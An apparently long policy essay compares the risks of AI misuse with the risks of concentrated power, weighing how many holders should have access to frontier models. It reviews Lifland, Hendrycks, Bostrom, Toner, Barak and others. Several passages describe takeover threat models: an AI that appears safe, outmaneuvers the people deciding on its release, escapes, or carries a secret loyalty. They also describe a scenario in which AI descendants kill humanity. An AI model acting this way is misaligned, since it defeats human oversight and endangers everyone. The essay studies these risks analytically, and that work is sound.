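Holders are not independent, so a single cause could disable every check at once, perhaps because all the holders fear losing access or because the model has a secret loyalty. If the chance of this is 20%, the best number of holders is still about five, but the loss at that number rises from 0.62% to 1.0%. No number of similar holders could then bring the power risk below 0.4%. One extra auditor without the shared weakness would cut that risk from 0.5% to 0.25%.

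One harm may also be much worse than the other. If misuse would be ten times as bad as a seizure of power, the best number of holders drops to one or two. A model that can design a pandemic virus should therefore have far fewer holders than one that can break into a bank, even if the same people apply for access to both.

With the table's riskier holders, a second holder is worth adding only if it cuts the chance of a seizure of power by at least 5%. Many recipients can't restrain another holder at all. A hospital that scans its own software, for example, adds to the misuse risk and leaves r at 1, so by this formula it should never get access. The case for giving the hospital access rests on the attacks its scanning prevents, which the formula leaves out.

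Holders also differ in power. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter AI: Reset to Zero, compared the about 31 million tokens used by a 36-hour research run inside a leading AI company with the roughly 3 million that a $200-a-month subscriber could use in the same time. Counting the company and the subscriber as one holder each would greatly overstate how well the subscriber can check the company.

The formula also leaves out time. It gives the same result whether outsiders get access today or in a year, although insiders could do a lot in that year.

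### Lifland's warning about delay

Eli Lifland's *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) advises against delaying a model's release unless its development and internal use slow down too. Lifland called this advice tentative and said it could easily change. When Lifland wrote it in late June, Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for four months without a public release, and the US government had just restricted Fable and GPT-5.6. The question has become more pressing since then, because Mills found staff at Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

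The argument is about an AI taking over, either for a goal no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group. In Lifland's simplified account, a company uses an AI for its own research, and that AI builds a more capable successor, which the company releases to the public. If the successor wants to take over and can, it does. Otherwise the company uses it for internal research, and the cycle repeats.

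Although the disaster comes after a public release, Lifland thinks testing a model just before release is too late, because the AI that built it has already shaped its goals. In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which doesn't share human goals. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. In 2030, years after anyone could have stopped it, one of Agent-5's descendants kills off humanity.

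A company could refuse to release such a system, but Lifland expects a system capable of taking over to be good at appearing safe and at outmaneuvering the people who decide on its release. It might also escape, or thieves might publish its weights. Even if none of this happened, competition would make such a useful product hard to hold back. One reader of the essay thought an AI was much more likely to take over from inside the company, which would make a check at release even less useful. Lawfare has also warned that a review focused on deployment may miss some of the most serious risks, which could come from internal use.

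Delay also does harm by leaving the public and lawmakers further behind in understanding what AI can do, keeping the best models in fewer hands, and depriving outsiders of tools for safety research and for reasoning and coordinating better. Sharing a model with selected partners avoids some of this harm, but Lifland thinks it misses most of the benefit, because only wide use shows what a model can do and makes society notice.

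#### Misuse in the short and long run

Lifland thinks delaying broader access reduces misuse in the near term, because it keeps the first really dangerous models away from attackers. The medium-term effect is unclear, because gradual releases teach people about the risks and let more defenders prepare, but also help attackers. In the long term, delay is probably harmful. The worst weapons may be ones that superintelligent AI has yet to invent, and protection against them will depend less on any particular defense than on how well society has coped with advanced AI in general. AI is advancing so fast that the medium and long term might together cover only the next one to five years.

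Lifland takes seriously a strategy of always keeping publicly available models well behind the frontier, so that defenders have better models than attackers. This might be the best protection against misuse for some time, but it would be expensive and require great discipline. If a much better model did reach the public, people would also be less prepared for it than if they had encountered each improvement in turn.

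#### Lifland's doubts

Lifland thinks the biggest downside of early release is plausibly that competitors can use or distill the model to speed up their AI research. Lifland guesses that the benefits outweigh this downside and that research blocks like Fable's could reduce it, though these blocks also obstruct some of the safety researchers whom early release should help.

Using a model internally first can also help a company judge whether the model's goals are safe. Lifland gives this some weight but would rather companies run such trials on lower-stakes work than on AI research. If a model can nearly automate AI research, Lifland prefers that the company release it publicly before using it for any research. Patel later proposed making this order compulsory. A model that is too dangerous for either public release or research use may be too dangerous to train.

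Delaying release might also be a first step toward slowing development itself. Lifland thinks this is quite possible, and asks people who favor delay for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

#### How far the argument goes

Lifland was wary of several existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, because they might delay release without slowing internal use. The worry about SB 53 seems exaggerated, because a developer can write the required report while testing the model, and the law also covers risks from internal use. Lifland also feared that making developers liable for harm would delay only public release, since internal use doesn't hurt anyone directly, but the hack of Hugging Face is evidence that it can.

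The essay's verdict on Mythos is harder to accept. Lifland thought Anthropic should have released the model soon after training because it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. That may be right, but lesser harms matter too, and an immediate release would have given criminals the model before Project Glasswing's partners could use it to fix their software. Lifland's case is strongest for a model that can do most of the work of building its successor, which Mythos couldn't do.

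Anthropic's measures of November 2026 partly meet what Lifland asked for. But a 14-day wait before research use is much shorter than an open-ended pause on releases, so the gap could keep growing.

### The case for restriction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a test for how widely to share any technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. If it helps defenders more than attackers, they favor spreading it widely. If it helps attackers more but the harm stays local, they consider the choice debatable. If it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe, they favor limiting its spread.

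They argue that AI capable of designing pathogens or attacking critical infrastructure fails this test. A virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a cure. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed, and power and water systems can run for years on unpatched software because operators can't shut them down for an update or the software's maker has gone out of business.

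Few groups have both the wish and the skill to kill on a large scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could give a similar group the expertise that Aum lacked.

Their remedy is to track advanced chips, protect model weights, and build safeguards into the models people can use. Virologists could get access to dangerous capabilities after an identity check. But countries would agree never to publish the weights of a model as skilled as an expert virologist.

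The three authors reject a single government project that aims for a monopoly on superintelligence, because rival states would sabotage it or escalate the conflict. They also don't try to keep the technology from other superpowers, since security that strict could take years to build and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They want major powers to deter one another while all of them keep weapons from terrorists. This arrangement may restrain a state that seeks to dominate others, but it gives a legislature no new way to restrain its own president.

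### Bostrom's black ball

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most general argument for restriction. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret or confiscate the materials, and somebody would eventually destroy a city out of malice, for ransom or just to see what happened. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, a difficulty Bostrom attributes to luck.

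The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half lasting over a decade. The danger arises because police can't reliably stop individuals, states can't reliably cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

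Bostrom estimates that screening out half of these people would reduce the danger by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, a thousand or a million to cause devastation, and halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. But in the toy model, halving q roughly halves the misuse risk, so the model may overstate how well vetting works against this kind of threat.

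Vetting works better while a technology is new. If only specialists in a few laboratories can use it for the first several years, checking them closely could give others time to build other defenses. This is a good argument for limiting early access to a model with advanced biological skills, but only if somebody builds those defenses before the skills spread.

Bostrom thinks that if anyone could use a technology to kill millions, any general solution would require extremely effective policing and, in some cases, global government. In one of his illustrations, everybody wears a device that films and listens to them all day while AI looks for suspicious behavior. This would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Governments might have to build such a system in advance, because the time between discovering the danger and needing protection could be hours or days.

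Bostrom concedes that such powers could help a despot survive a rebellion, and that a captured world government might never let anyone try a better system. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether surveillance would be worth its costs. Critics sometimes miss how conditional the argument is, as one commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out.

### Using the delay to adapt

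In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner shares most of Hendrycks and colleagues' fears. She agrees that AI may soon help people carry out terrible attacks, that some will try, and that society isn't ready. But she thinks trying to withhold these capabilities indefinitely would fail and damage freedom.

A government can monitor the frontier, because the best models always need enormous computing clusters. It can't monitor a fixed skill this way, such as helping a novice make smallpox, because the cost of training a model to have that skill keeps falling. At the rate Heim and Pilz found, a skill that cost $100 million to train would cost about $170,000 five years later.

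Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear controls have been burdensome even without this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and argues that the controls were enforceable because bombs depend on a scarce physical material.

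Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads, which Heim and Pilz call the critical period, as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Toner supports delaying the spread of dangerous models by months or even a couple of years to lengthen the buffer. Forecasting a capability before it arrives also lengthens it.

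In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) urged governments to limit the spread of advanced AI and also to reduce the harm from AI that has spread. They pointed out that limits also block useful work and become less feasible as more companies learn to build advanced AI.

Toner admits that adaptation may fail. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and AI that people can't control, she is pessimistic about humanity's chances. Her argument covers only misuse by people, since society has much less experience adapting to machines smarter than itself. Toner suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want only a short delay, in which case they agree with her more than either side realizes.

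A delay that nobody uses to adapt only postpones the attacks, while insiders get further ahead.

Boaz Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes how restricting access to AI models could go wrong. After a terrorist attack that uses AI, a frightened US government bars new models from general use and reserves them for AI research and national security. Rumors spread about what they can do. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret program, until one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Barak, who works at OpenAI, offers this as a rough sketch of one possible disaster, but it shows how withholding models from terrorists could lead to a much larger conflict.

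### Concentration as a danger in itself

Konwinski accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to treating concentration as the solution. He argues that good intentions are no substitute for a system of government. AI may become as basic to the economy as railroads or electricity, so whoever controls access will influence who can start a business, do research or compete.

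Konwinski also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many capable people could challenge accepted ideas and find mistakes, and AI will need the same scrutiny. This argument is persuasive for errors that society can recover from. Investigators can learn from a plane crash and help make the next plane safer, but they might not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic.

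Konwinski's alternative is a shared research institution with frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models, so that scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private company. Konwinski concedes that the institution's budget would never match those of the largest companies. In the toy model, the institution would add only a few holders, and they would have the skills to check a developer, so the proposal is much safer than publishing everything.

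Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants to spread power much further. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that in a July article he called "balance of power" the foundation of safety. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* repeats the idea. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), also considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants many people to have advanced AI.

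David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that strategists struggled to keep the peace between two nuclear powers, so nobody should expect 8.3 billion armed players to find a stable balance easily. If one person in a billion tried to cause a catastrophe and nobody could stop them, at least one catastrophe would be almost certain. Zuckerberg's plan therefore depends on other people's AI blocking nearly every attempt. Wroe notes that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats, where blocking is hardest. Wroe also rejects the choice between open access and control by a few, and wants elected governments to regulate access. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has AI, when people may be unable to control the AI at all.

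### Comparing the two harms

Hacking and biological attacks are so different that it helps to compare each with a seizure of power separately.

| | Hacking | Biological attack | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Common already, though very large attacks are rare | Very rare so far | Unknown. Coups are rare in mature democracies, and advanced AI would change the conditions |
| Severity | From one company to a national power grid | Possibly millions or billions of deaths | A whole country loses control of its government, perhaps for generations |
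| Reversibility | Owners can usually rebuild their systems | Vaccines may end an outbreak, but the deaths are permanent | Low if machines replace the police and soldiers who might refuse orders |
| Warning time | Often months between the first capable model and open-weight copies | Possibly only hours or days after a simple method appears | Years if a leader weakens the courts, possibly none if plotters work in secret |
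| Who can respond | Software makers, system owners, AI developers and police | Health agencies, vaccine makers and DNA suppliers | Courts, legislators, soldiers and staff, unless the plotters control them |

Judged by probability alone, hacking is the first harm to worry about, because it happens all the time and better tools make it easier. But a rarer harm can have a higher expected cost. In an invented example, ten $1 billion attacks a year cost $10 billion, while a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 billion a year. This kind of calculation can't settle whether the rarer harm is a pandemic or a dictatorship, because nobody has reliable figures for either.

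A developer that waits can still release a model next year, but it can never take back published weights. This is a strong argument against publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological skills. It doesn't justify restricting access to insiders indefinitely, because they could also do something irreversible while everyone else waits.

How early a problem is noticed depends on whether anyone is looking for it. Attackers often leave traces when they buy materials or break into systems. Barak warns that failures inside a company or a security agency can go unnoticed because fewer people examine what the AI is doing.

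Misuse and concentration of power differ most in who can respond to them. Buck Shlegeris's *Two different meanings of “misuse”* distinguishes weak actors who gain new destructive abilities from powerful ones who use AI to tighten their control. Refusal training can stop a customer who wants help making a virus, but it does much less against an executive or official who legitimately controls the model and can order the safeguards removed. A developer that worries only about misuse can therefore strengthen every safeguard without making it any easier for others to limit the developer's own power.

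### Disagreements about facts

Part of the dispute is whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Barak expects defenders to gain more in cybersecurity, because AI makes bugs cheaper to fix and could install updates for a hospital that can't afford security staff. Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to gain more against infrastructure, but they agree that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser can be resilient. They and Barak disagree largely about how fast neglected systems can catch up. A government could test this by giving AI agents to a hundred water companies and measuring how long each takes to install a critical fix.

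The balance between attackers and defenders is less certain in biology. Barak has no clear view of it and sees refusals as a way to buy time. Lifland suspects it is worse for defenders than in cybersecurity, but notes that models can refuse biological requests without hindering many defenders. Both views support stricter limits on biology than on hacking.

People also disagree about the speed of progress. If AI improves very fast, a delay of several months may be too short to rebuild a water system's security but long enough for insiders to gain several generations of models. People who expect faster progress should be less confident in Toner's plan and more worried about the gap Lifland describes.

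The LessWrong post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that if a single cheap weapon can devastate the world, defenders have to protect against every such weapon, while an attacker can pick the one they neglected or start two pandemics at once. It concludes that some central authority must control the technology first and remove its dangerous uses before sharing it. A reader replied that bioweapons are slow, that drones can stop other drones, and that small groups may be able to hurt a powerful state but won't defeat it.

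They also disagree about how rulers would behave. The post's author thinks most people would probably live well even if a handful of leaders controlled superintelligence, because AI would make everyone so rich that a few mildly generous leaders could cheaply support the whole population. The reader answers that people also enjoy power over others, and that ordinary people gained political rights when firearms made them dangerous to their rulers. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that powerful people are only modestly worse than average. History is a poor guide here because past rulers always needed other people's labor and obedience.

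### Disagreements about values

If everyone knew for certain that the rulers would be generous, some people would accept the arrangement, but others would still object because they could never remove those rulers. No evidence about living standards would change the objectors' minds. The post's author cares mainly that the poorest people live comfortably, while the reader cares most about how evenly power is divided and expects comfort to disappear if the division is uneven.

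People also differ over how much freedom to give up for safety. Two people might agree that constant surveillance would prevent one attack in fifty years but disagree about whether to live under it.

How far ahead people look also matters. Lifland thinks early release looks good on most people's beliefs and values, unless they care only about misuse over the next few weeks or months. A hospital director may have good reason to think mainly about those months. Someone who cares equally about people born centuries from now will give more weight to a permanent dictatorship and a pandemic that civilization might not survive.

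Such differences can change the answer as much as facts do. If two people accept every probability in the toy model's first column, but one thinks a seizure of power is ten times as bad as the other does, that person would choose eight holders and the other would choose five. Making every holder ten times safer produces the same change.
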